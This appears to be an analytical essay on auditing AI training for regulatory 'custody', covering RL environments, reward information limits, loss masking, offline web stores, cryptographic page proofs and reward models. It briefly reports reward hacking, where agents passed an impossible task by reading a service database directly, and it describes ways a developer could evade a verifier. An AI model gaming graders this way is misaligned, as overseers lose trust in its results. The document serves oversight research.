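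Cursor's synthetic tasks are harder to check in this way. In one method, an AI agent removes a feature from a working codebase, and the task is to put it back. Because a model generates these tasks, the Prover would have to save every task and also account for that model's training.

### Who builds the environments

Developers buy some environments and build others themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the purchase price at $200 to $2,000 per task. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack might cost $300,000. Contracts often reach six or seven figures per quarter. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, so suppliers also sell the same environment to several labs. A Verifier might be able to inspect a shared environment once for all the labs that bought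 it.

The business has grown quickly in 2026. In February, Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, a data supplier to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now worked mostly on reinforcement learning. Scale AI's own, narrower figure is that nearly half of its new data projects for training involve reinforcement-learning environments. In July, the data company Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that had recreated hundreds of business applications and already supplied frontier labs. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that Mercor's network of more than five million experts writes the tasks and the checks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that another startup, Plato, pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations, and that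 the training firm micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data for similar environments.

The knowledge in an environment may come from an accountant whom the developer has never met, working for a supplier's supplier. A developer's log could name the vendor without showing where a task came from. One researcher whom Barber and Denain interviewed wondered how to make sure that contractors weren't just using language models to write the tasks. If they were, another model would have helped shape the training without appearing in any record. Suppliers also don't always know how a lab uses their environments, or even whether it uses them for reinforcement learning.

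### How much of the training compute is reinforcement learning?

It is hard to say how much of a frontier model's training happens in environments. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula for the best split of a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning, which may differ from the split used in practice. It puts the best share for reinforcement learning at about 20% for a model with 50 million weights and 28% for one with 680 million. Frontier models are so much larger that extending this upward trend to them would be guesswork.

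Reinforcement learning accounts for a larger share of a training run when measured in chip time than in arithmetic. It spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that pretraining achieves 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5–20%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a run that devoted 28% of its arithmetic to reinforcement learning would devote about 44% of its chip time to it.

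*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the Pro language model and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash. For Pro, 43.8% of the money was spent on generating rollouts, 43.5% on updating the model and 12.7% on grading. If the developer had saved every rollout and reward, a Verifier could rerun all the updates for roughly $1.1 million without generating or grading the rollouts again. Checking that the saved rollouts and grades were genuine would cost extra.

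Purchases of environments are small next to compute budgets. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. They also cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on compute per task during training, so a task that is cheap to buy can still waste a lot of compute.

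### One lineage for each episode

The Accio Team's process for Occamy shows how much of this a developer can record when it has a reason to. The team links each attempt at a task, which it calls an *episode*, to a particular version of the task and environment, a checkpoint, a grader and a budget. It uses an episode for training only if the released task, the recorded effects on the environment and the grade all belong to the same *lineage*.

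Before the model attempts a task, the team fix the grading criteria and identify each task release by hashes of its contents, including the prompt, the starting state, the tools and the grader. A trial run has to show that the task is solvable, and deliberately bad attempts have to score lower.

While the model works, a proxy between it and the environment records the exact tokens going in and out, along with the model version. A saved chat isn't enough, because converting text back into tokens can produce different tokens from the originals. For tasks that change data in a simulated service, the team compares the log of tool calls with the service's own log. Every change in the service's log must match a tool call, and every call that should change something must have an entry in that log. The team seals the record when the attempt ends, before the grader scores it.

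If any part is missing or doesn't match, the team quarantines the episode. Otherwise, a server crash would count as a failure by the model, and training would lower the probability of good actions. The team also counts the episodes it collects, admits and quarantines, so there is at least some record of those it discards.

This is close to the record a custody regime would need, though the team built it to get cleaner training data. They published the weights, a subset of the data and much of the infrastructure code, but the manifests that link everything are internal. The manifests' hashes would reveal an accidental change, but a dishonest Prover could still rewrite the whole record because nobody outside the team received the hashes before training. The lineage also begins at an existing checkpoint, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it doesn't cover the training that produced most of the model's general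 ability.

### Rollouts that become a corpus again

Developers also save successful rollouts and train models to imitate them. Barber and Denain describe this as a secondary use of environments, more popular with labs behind the frontier because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to set up. Imitation needs only one good attempt per task, whereas group-relative learning needs several attempts with different results.

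Occamy's training included 14,998 such demonstrations, totaling 403.3 million tokens, or about 27,000 each on average. At this stage the generated experience is a static corpus, so a Prover can filter and hash it in advance like any other.

The hashes don't record how the rollouts were produced, and any fault in the grading carries over with the rollouts. The Accio Team describe a task that was impossible because it required a broken tool. Some attempts passed anyway by reading the service's database directly, and a developer selecting tasks by pass rate would have kept this one and rewarded the workaround. When the team audited 4,352 rollouts, they confirmed only four cases of cheating, all on the same task.

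For each demonstration, the team records the task release it came from and lists the task's author separately from the teacher that carried it out. From the text alone, a Verifier could tell whether a demonstration contained prohibited material, but not which model had produced it or what that model had been rewarded for.

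## Can practice and reward teach a model something its corpus left out?

A corpus log omits rollouts and rewards, and the more a model can learn from them, the more this omission matters. One way to estimate how much it can learn is to calculate how much information a reward can carry.

### One bit per episode

A pass-or-fail reward answers a single yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one *bit* of information, and less if the answer is predictable. If the model passes a task with probability $p$, the average is

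$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail reward provides an average of 1 bit of information per attempt when the model passes 50% of the time, about 0.12 bits when it passes one time in 64, and none when it always fails.

Text gives a model much more information than reward does because the model gets a correction at every token. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines estimates that training text provides about 1 bit per token, or about 25 bits for a 25-token sentence.

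The rewards from a million episodes of 10,000 tokens each carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. If one episode in 64 succeeds, they carry less than 15 kilobytes. Training on documents of the same total length, 10 billion tokens, would provide about 10 billion bits. The gap is wider for long agent tasks. According to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a model may have to write more than a million tokens on such a task to get one bit, whereas pretraining text provides about 3 bits per token for most of the run.

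Schulman also gives a more formal version. A simple reinforcement-learning update $G$ multiplies a direction, which depends only on what the model wrote, by the attempt's advantage. Only the advantage depends on the grader's reward function $R$, so

$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{Adv})$$

The left side is the information the update carries about the reward function, given everything earlier in training. The right side is the information in the advantage. If the advantage can take $B$ different values, the limit is $\log_2 B$ bits per episode, however large the model is.

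If rewards carry so little information, a very small add-on to a model should be able to hold all of it. Thinking Machines tested this with *LoRA*, a method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. One run used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on for a Llama model with 8 billion weights has 3 million trainable numbers, and training it worked as well as training the whole model. When the team trained on documents instead, small add-ons fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

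A million bits is enough to matter for the biology rule, since a hundred articles of 10,000 tokens contain about that much. But to reach that ceiling, a grader would have to check something new and well chosen about the articles in every episode. Most graders check the same few things each time, such as whether the tests pass.

Some training methods give the model more than one bit. A grader can give partial credit, though Oxford AIGI doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. The limit does not apply to Cursor's hints, which give Composer 2.5 a target for every token after a mistake. The formal argument also assumes that the rollout contains no information about the reward function. That assumption is reasonable for a maths problem where the model writes every word, but it fails for an agent that can read the output of a test.

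### The text that tools return

A search result or an opened file can add thousands of tokens to a rollout. Whether the model trains on them depends on a setting called *loss masking*.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine that returned three passages at a time from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They marked each token $y_t$ with $I_t = 1$ if the model wrote it and $I_t = 0$ if it came from a passage. Leaving out some details of the algorithm, training then minimises

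$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_t I_t\, A_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $h_t$ is everything in the rollout before that token. The retrieved tokens drop out of the sum but remain in $h_t$, so the model reads them without training to predict them.

On seven question-answering datasets, a model with 7 billion weights averaged 43.1% when tool output was masked during training and 34.3% when it wasn't. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports a smaller difference for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, 36.1% with masking against 34.5% without. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to current practice, treats masking as essential when models imitate recorded agent sessions. A model that trains on tool output may learn to invent search results instead of running the search.

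Retrieved text still influences the update when it is masked. Suppose a search returns the virology article and the model uses it to answer correctly. The update makes the model's own words more likely when the article is in its context. If the model copied a paragraph of the article into its reasoning, the mask does not cover the copy, because it counts as the model's writing. A log of masked tokens would therefore omit some of the prohibited text that the model trained on.

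Some evidence suggests that models retain little of what the mask covers. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained agents to work in a computer terminal, then measured how well the agents predicted the terminal's output in 2,168 rollouts by another model. Ordinary masked training made the agents better at their tasks but barely changed their predictions' accuracy. However, the test measured knowledge of how terminals behave, and a model might retain more of an article that it retrieved and quoted hundreds of times.

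Developers also have a reason to remove the mask. The *ECHO* method adds a second training target, predicting the terminal's responses, with a weight of 0.05. A model with 14 billion parameters trained this way solved 10.8% of tasks on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark on the first attempt, compared with 5.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *ECHO* and *Search-R1* use unmasked text differently, so their seemingly opposite results don't necessarily conflict. Without the mask, Jin and colleagues' algorithm makes a retrieved passage more or less likely depending on whether the model's answer was right, which is a poor reason to change the passage's probability. *ECHO* trains on the output as ordinary text, with a small weight. When Shrivastava and colleagues raised the weight to 0.2, some runs collapsed into rollouts whose output was easy to predict but useless.

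Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, removed the mask on tool output at an earlier stage, when the model imitates recorded sessions. Tool output made up about 45% of the tokens. With the same reinforcement learning afterward, removing the mask raised a 4-billion-weight model's first-attempt success rate from 5.6% to 7.2%. An 8-billion-weight model did slightly worse on first attempts but solved more tasks within 16 attempts.

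Without a mask, the one-bit estimate no longer applies. If each of a million episodes contained 5,000 tokens of retrieved documents, those tokens would offer about 5 billion bits, and failed attempts would contribute as much as successful ones. A training transcript therefore needs to record whether each token was a training target and with what weight. The Verifier can check this by rerunning the update, since the mask is part of the training code.

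### Why a few bits can be enough

Counting bits gives an upper bound on new information, but even a little information can greatly change what a model does. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes this point about choosing the best of several training runs. Picking one run out of eight conveys at most three bits, but one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one.

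In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The model's average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all of the weights raised it to 55.2%, so adjusting 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the full gain. Because 26 bytes can't hold much mathematical knowledge, the model must already have had most of the ability, and training made it use that ability more often.

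Rewards can improve a model's score even when they carry no information about the right answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards to a Qwen maths model at random. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

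Shao and colleagues' explanation starts with a safeguard in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can move a probability. The limit happens to favour behaviour that is already common. This Qwen model often reasons by writing code that it never runs, and training with random rewards raised the frequency of that behaviour from 65% to over 90%.

Another possibility is that the model had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites an experiment in which Qwen and a Llama model were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, and the Llama model reconstructed 3.8%. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The *Spurious Rewards Paradox* study (2026) also suggests that random rewards push the model towards recalling stored answers. But Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*,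 argue that random rewards can help even on benchmarks the model hasn't seen. According to the review, the question is still open, partly because the experiments used different prompts and models.

All of these explanations attribute the gain to something the model had already learned in pretraining. Under a custody regime, a harmless-looking reward could therefore bring out prohibited knowledge that the corpus filter missed. The environment's record would contain no hazardous text, because the model saw that text during pretraining.

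### Does reinforcement learning create ability or bring it out?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can do more than make a model more reliable. Much of the argument relies on *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If training only improves reliability, the original model should match the trained one given enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. The base models could solve nearly all the problems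 that the trained models could.

Because a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right answer, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one benchmark. For 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had solved, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Coding tasks, where guessing is much harder, showed the same pattern.

Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, raised the curve at every $k$, so the student learned to solve problems that its base model could not. This fits the bit count, since a written solution offers thousands of bits and a reward offers only one.

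The newest evidence mostly supports Yue and colleagues. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from and split each gain into three parts:

- **Finishing** means answering before the token limit.
- **Reliability** means being right more often among the answers that the model finishes.
- **Reach** means solving problems on which the original model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong, minus the reverse.

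Most of the change came from finishing answers when the original models often ran out of tokens, and from reliability when they had enough. Reach, or solving problems the original models could not, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of these successes held up on closer inspection. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small maths model. After training, the model solved 29 problems it had previously got wrong, but the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts.

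Some evidence suggests that practice and reward can teach a model new abilities. ProRL, a 2025 project with an unusually long run of reinforcement learning, reported that its model could solve problems beyond its base model's range. Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, and found that its entire gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing in time, though this doesn't show what happened on the tasks ProRL used. In the study of the 29 problems, another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the study attributes partly to modest new reasoning ability.

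If a model never succeeds at a task, a pass-or-fail reward gives it nothing to learn from. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof of this for a family of algorithms. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that helps the model to its first success with a little guidance from a teacher on problems just out of reach, then lets reinforcement learning take over. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. But the first success came from the teacher, so a custody record would have to include that help.

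A second way is to combine simpler skills. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can practise steps it sometimes gets right and then chain them into solutions it could not produce before. In a hypothetical ten-step task, a model that gets each step right half the time would succeed in about one attempt in 1,000. If practice raised its success rate on each step to 90%, it would complete the whole task in about 35% of attempts.

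In one sense, training added nothing in this example, because the original model already had a small chance of success. But a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt worked, while one that succeeds a third of the time may be very useful. Even if Yue and colleagues are right, a regulator who cares about what a model can do for its users can't treat reinforcement learning as harmless.

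These studies also used open models with at most 32 billion weights, and mostly tested them on maths and coding. Yue and colleagues suggest that richer interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. Frontier developers use larger models and longer agent tasks, so their results could differ.

### Learning without human examples

Practice can create ability in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It received the rules but no human games, and it beat the strongest programs of the time. The rules fit on a few pages, so almost all of its skill came from searching through possible moves and training on what it found. The one-bit limit doesn't rule this out, because it applies to information that arrives from outside, not to what a system can compute from information it already has.

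*Absolute Zero* (2025) applied a similar idea to language models. The model generates its own programming tasks, a code interpreter checks the answers, and this stage of training uses no human-written tasks or solutions. Unlike AlphaZero, which started from scratch, the model had already gone through ordinary pretraining. In 2026 AI systems also proved mathematical theorems that had been open for decades, and no corpus could have contained those proofs. It is hard to say how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning and how much from pretraining or from computation at the time of use.

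In games and mathematics, a winning move or a proof follows from the rules, so a system with enough computing power can find it and a program can check it. Much of biology instead depends on facts that someone has to measure, such as the effect of a particular mutation on a virus. A model can't discover these facts through practice unless the environment already contains the information, perhaps in a dataset, a simulator or the grader.

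This makes the biology rule somewhat easier to enforce. A Verifier checking whether an environment taught prohibited facts can concentrate on the places where those facts could be. General skills are harder to contain. Practice on harmless tasks could make a model better at planning experiments or finding out why one failed, and the model could then apply those skills to hazardous work.

### What filtering the corpus achieved

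The *Deep Ignorance* experiments give the best indication of how these limits apply to biology. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted retraining on 300 million tokens. If each token carries one bit, that is about 300 times as much information as the rewards from a million pass-or-fail episodes could carry. The comparison is rough, because much of the information in a text concerns its exact wording, but it suggests that ordinary rewards alone would be a slow way to restore the missing facts.

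The work on latent ability also suggests why safeguards added after pretraining fail so much sooner. They change how a model behaves but seem to leave most of its knowledge in place, so a little further training can bring it out again. Filtering leaves less knowledge to bring out, though a filter misses some documents and a model may be able to infer some facts from general biology.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information in their prompt, so a search tool could help them earn rewards in a training environment. The retraining attacks used documents, so they don't measure how much of that information would stay in the weights. A direct test would train the filtered models on biology tasks with and without a search tool, then remove the tool to see what they had retained.

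## What changes when a model uses the live web while it trains?

A model with a search tool can read text during training that its developer has never seen. In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on the open web.

Suppose a model is asked how many stations a city's new tram line had when it opened. It writes some reasoning and a search query. A search service returns ten results, each with a title, an address and a short excerpt, and the model picks which pages to read. A second agent reads those pages in segments from the top, notes whatever is relevant, and stops reading a page if the first segments aren't useful. The model receives only these notes. It can make up to ten tool calls before it answers.

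The reward compares the words of the answer with those of a reference answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the reference, and $R$ is the share of words in the reference that appear in the answer. If the reference is "12 stations" and the model writes "it had 12 stations", then $P$ is 0.5, $R$ is 1 and the reward is about 0.67. In *Search-R1*, Jin and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, so the same answer would have received a reward of 0.

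The developer can save all the text in this rollout, but a Verifier can't confirm that the text is genuine just by repeating the search. The ranking depends on the search company's index and code at that moment, and often on where the query came from. The page may also have changed or disappeared. Some sites block automated visitors by sending irrelevant content or nothing, so Zheng and colleagues' system had to retry. It also reused the results of identical queries for a set period, such as seven days, so two attempts in the same week could get the same ranking, while an attempt a month later might get a different one.

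The evidence that could settle the matter is on other people's servers. The search company may know what its index contained, and the site's owner may know what the page said, but neither has promised to keep that information for an auditor. The auditor would also have many requests to check. Each DeepResearcher update used 256 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 4,096 rollouts and up to 40,960 tool calls.

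Zheng and colleagues dropped every question that the original model answered correctly without searching at least once in ten tries. This filter is a sensible way to teach searching, but if it were applied to biology questions, it would produce an environment that rewards a model specifically for finding facts its corpus left out.

### Does a search agent need the live web?

Zheng and colleagues call training on the real web "a fundamental requirement" for robust research skills. Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite in *LiteResearcher*. They trained a model with 4 billion weights entirely on a stored copy of the web, then tested it on the live web. The table compares both systems with an alternative.

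| System | What it searched during training | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 2018 copy of Wikipedia | Average of seven question sets | 54.2% |
| DeepResearcher | Live web | The same seven sets | 61.8% |
| AgentCPM-Explore | Live web | GAIA, a test for AI assistants | 63.9% |
| LiteResearcher | Stored copy of about 32 million web pages | GAIA | 71.3% |

The first two scores are averages of figures from Zheng and colleagues, who used another model to judge the answers. They tested Search-R1 on its Wikipedia copy and DeepResearcher on the whole web, so the gap partly reflects what each could look up. Under the stricter word-matching score, Search-R1 did better on two of the seven sets, the two it had trained on. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Search-R1 averaged 12.7 percentage points higher than a model that received retrieved passages without this training.

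Zheng and colleagues also tested R1-Searcher, which had trained on a local collection, with access to the real web. On a set of questions that need facts from outside Wikipedia, it scored 65.6% and DeepResearcher scored 72.8%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the R1-Searcher setup restricted every query to Wikipedia.

LiteResearcher trained on stored web pages, while AgentCPM-Explore, a model of the same size, trained on the live web. LiteResearcher scored higher on all eight benchmarks that Qu and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning raised its GAIA score 15.7 percentage points above its score after imitation training, while AgentCPM-Explore gained 3.8 points. AgentCPM-Explore's developers blamed the unstable web for much of the noise in their rewards. If a page fails to load, the model gets a low reward for a failure it didn't cause. The two projects also used different training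 questions, so the stored pages may not explain the whole difference.

These results suggest that the breadth of the collection matters more than whether it is live. An encyclopedia is a poor substitute for the web, but 32 million pages from over a million domains seem to be enough to teach a small model to search. Reading a page took about 0.17 seconds from the stored copy and 7.9 seconds through a commercial page reader. LiteResearcher made 73.2 million tool calls during training, which Qu and colleagues estimate would have cost between $59,000 and $243,000 through commercial services.

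### OpenAI's offline store

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had removed live web access from all training of its most advanced models, which now search and browse a cached copy, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the change followed a series of incidents.

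OpenAI runs all reinforcement learning for its frontier models in what it calls an offline world, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外*. OpenAI indexes and caches web pages in advance, and the models use them to practise searching, browsing and operating web applications. Agents may not use the live web during training and most evaluations. The isolation is incomplete because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

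OpenAI justified the rule by citing the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and plans to keep it until safeguards improve. The rule is meant for containment, so any benefit for custody is a side effect. A store built for containment doesn't have to be frozen, hashed or open to an outsider, so a regulator would have to require those things separately.

Constantin reports that Anthropic made a similar change on 9 October, but for its internal evaluations. Evaluations normally leave a model's weights alone, so we can't tell from this what Anthropic's models can reach while they train. Cursor's Composer 2 has a web search tool, but the tool could have run on stored pages during training, even if it is live in the finished product. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues described the technical details of commercial research agents as completely opaque. For most large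 developers, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether models train on the live web or on stored pages.

### What a Verifier gains from a store

If the developer freezes the store of web pages before the run, the pages become a static corpus, although the rollouts that use them are still generated experience. The Prover can hash every page, publish a commitment and filter out prohibited documents. The Verifier can then repeat a search and check that it returns the recorded result.

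To make this work, the Prover must save the search engine along with the pages. LiteResearcher's engine turns each page's title and summary into a list of numbers and looks for pages whose numbers are close to the query's. A different version of the software that computes the numbers could rank the pages differently.

A frozen store would also fix a weakness of letting the Verifier supply the sampling seed, which is that the Prover can still make up what the tools return. If the Prover commits to the store before the run, the search tool can return only text that the Prover chose before it knew the weights. A Verifier could then regenerate a whole rollout, using the checkpoint and seed to reproduce what the model writes and the store and search engine to reproduce what it reads. This is an inference from how the two methods fit together. Regenerating the rollout would also require the Prover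 to commit to any second model that takes notes on the pages.

Filtering the store is feasible. Its 32 million pages come to about 320 billion tokens, roughly 5% of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, assuming about 10,000 tokens per page, the figure Qu and colleagues use to estimate costs.

But a filtering mistake could do more damage here. During pretraining, a model sees a wrongly included virology article once or a few times, but it can fetch the same article from a searchable store whenever that helps it earn a reward. LiteResearcher read 27.4 million pages during training, an average of less than one read per page in the store, but the reads may not have been spread evenly. A custody log should therefore record how often the model opened each page and in which rollouts.

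A filter that checks pages one at a time can also miss information that emerges only when the pages are combined. In one test, LiteResearcher had to name an author from six biographical clues, and no single page contained the answer. It ran 35 searches, visited 47 pages, ruled out more than 20 candidates and eventually found an interview that mentioned a childhood nightmare about a wolf. An agent with this skill could assemble a prohibited answer from individually harmless pages.

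### Chosen pages and simulated services

Researchers also have to choose which pages go into the store. Qu and colleagues started with Wikipedia and BBC News articles and had a language model write questions about them. For each question that passed their quality checks, they ran a live web search and added the related pages to the store. They also deleted the article the question came from, so the model would have to find the answer in other pages.

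The questions therefore determined which pages went into the store. A Prover who wanted a model to learn virology could write innocent-looking questions and let an ordinary search engine supply the pages. Each page would be genuine, and its hash would match. The Verifier would need the questions, the queries, the dates and a list of the deleted pages to detect the pattern. If the store grows between stages of training, each version also needs its own commitment.

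Some tasks need more than stored pages. If a model practises booking a ticket, for example, something has to respond when it submits the form. An ordinary program can do this, and the Prover can commit to its code and starting data. A language model can also simulate the website, in which case the responses come from that model's weights. *ZeroSearch* does this for search, using a model to imitate a search engine's output. Even if a developer removed every virology article from the store, the simulator could still reproduce the content of one from its weights.

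The model in training also writes search queries, form entries, and perhaps forum posts. On the live web, this text can change other people's sites, and a later rollout may read the result. An offline service keeps the text inside the environment, but if the service isn't reset between attempts, one rollout can still leave a message that another learns from. The training transcript should include the state of each service at the start of every rollout.

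### Recording every response at the network boundary

A developer who wants to keep using the live web could instead record all traffic where it enters and leaves their systems. Every request would pass through one proxy server, which would save the request and its response, along with the time and the rollout they belonged to. Because web traffic is usually encrypted, the proxy would have to open the encrypted connection to each site itself and then pass on the readable text.

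A developer could store the pages without much difficulty. If each of LiteResearcher's 27.4 million page reads had returned 10,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token, the text would take up about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Images and scripts would take up more space. The proxy could also filter each page, and the developer could wait for slower checks to finish before using a rollout to update the model.

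The proxy's record is complete only if no traffic bypasses the proxy, and connections for monitoring and testing are an obvious place to look for gaps. The record contains what arrived at the boundary, which may differ from what the model read. In DeepResearcher, the second agent's notes came between the page and the model. A Verifier would need a second record made at the model itself, like the exact token log that the Accio Team kept for Occamy, along with the code and any model that turned the page into those tokens.

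Trust is a bigger problem, because the Prover would normally run the proxy. The Prover could send the Verifier a hash of each response as it arrives, so that the record couldn't be changed later, but it could still invent a response and hash that. The Verifier could run the proxy instead, but it would then see every query the developer's models make, and many developers would probably object.

### Proofs that a site served a page

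Encryption doesn't solve this problem. When a browser connects to a secure website, the site proves its identity with a digital signature that anyone can check, but the signature covers only the opening of the connection. The two sides then agree on shared secret keys, which protect the page itself. The visitor could use these keys to forge a page that looks just as authentic. Only the visitor knows that it didn't, so a saved connection can't convince anyone else.

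Protocols such as TLSNotary get around this by splitting the visitor's keys with a third party, the notary. Neither party has the complete keys during the connection, so they must perform the cryptographic steps together. The visitor commits to what it received before it could have forged anything, so the notary can vouch for the record. The website doesn't have to change anything. In a custody regime, the Verifier could act as the notary, and the protocol could hide the page's content from it until an audit.

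The joint calculation makes each connection slower and requires more computation, which is a problem when thousands of rollouts are waiting for pages. With an offline store, that work happens before the run. If each proof took ten seconds (an illustrative figure), proving 32 million pages would take one machine about ten years, or 1,000 machines about four days. Alternatively, the Verifier could demand proofs for a random sample of pages, provided the Prover didn't know in advance which pages would be chosen.

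Such a proof shows that a particular site sent a particular page to a particular visitor. It can also show that a search company returned results in a particular order, but not why. However, the Prover could publish specially composed text on a website it owns, fetch it during training and obtain a valid proof. A safer rule would admit only pages that an independent archive had collected before the run. The Prover could still choose among those pages, but it could not write new ones to suit the current weights.

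### Experiments that nobody can replay

Suppose a model in training designs experiments for an automated laboratory, where robots prepare samples and instruments measure the results. The developer can save every measurement, and a Verifier can rerun the gradient update from the saved numbers. But rerunning the experiment usually gives a slightly different number, because the materials and conditions are never exactly the same.

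A small difference can change a pass-or-fail grade. Suppose the model earns a reward if a chemical yield exceeds 50%. The true yield is 49%, repeated measurements have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the Prover reports 51%. An honest measurement would be at least that high about a quarter of the time, so repeating the experiment can't show whether this reading was false.

Repeats can reveal a consistent bias. If the Verifier repeated 100 such experiments once each, the average difference between the first and second readings should be close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.4 points. A Prover that had added 2 points to every result would be easy to detect. One that had altered only the five results closest to the threshold would shift the average by 0.1 points and probably go undetected. Instruments that sign each reading as they produce it would help more, as long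 as the Verifier also had some assurance about what was in the sample.

A model that trains with a laboratory can learn facts that have to be measured, which weakens the reassuring argument that practice alone can't teach a model such facts. The model could learn something hazardous that no document describes, and a rule about documents wouldn't cover it. A regulator would need to control which organisms, materials and procedures the laboratory may use during training.

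## Can human and AI feedback be traced to a source?

Developers rely on opinions to judge whether an answer is clear or tactful, because no instrument or test suite can measure those qualities. Suppose a model writes two answers, A and B, to a question about storing vaccines, and a paid rater picks A. The log gains one *label*, which records that A beat B.

The developer uses many such labels to train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number for each answer. The standard Bradley–Terry formula turns two of these numbers, $r_A$ and $r_B$, into a probability:

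$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the formula predicts that a rater will pick A 73% of the time. Training minimises $-\log P$ for the choice the rater made. That loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if they picked B, so a surprising label changes the reward model more. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%.

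Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model's scores without consulting the labels again. A thousand updates with 4,096 rollouts each, as in DeepResearcher, would need about 4.1 million scores. If the reward model had learned from 77,000 labels, it would produce about 53 scores per label, all for answers no rater had seen.

A Verifier can check much of this path. The Prover can hash the labels before reward model training begins, and the Verifier can rerun parts of that training and use the saved reward model to recompute any score. If the developer collects new labels during the run, the Prover must commit to each new version of the reward model separately.

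Finding out what a single label contributed is much harder. The Verifier would have to train the reward model without that label and then repeat the reinforcement learning, because different scores lead to different rollouts. The rater's reasons are also missing, so nobody can tell whether the rater preferred A for its tone or for its closeness to a prohibited article.

### What a reward model knows before the first label

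A complete set of labels also leaves out the language model that the reward model was built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favoured "Freedom".

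Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models narrowed only during about the first third of training. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 preferences, and still did not close the gap between either model and one built on Qwen.

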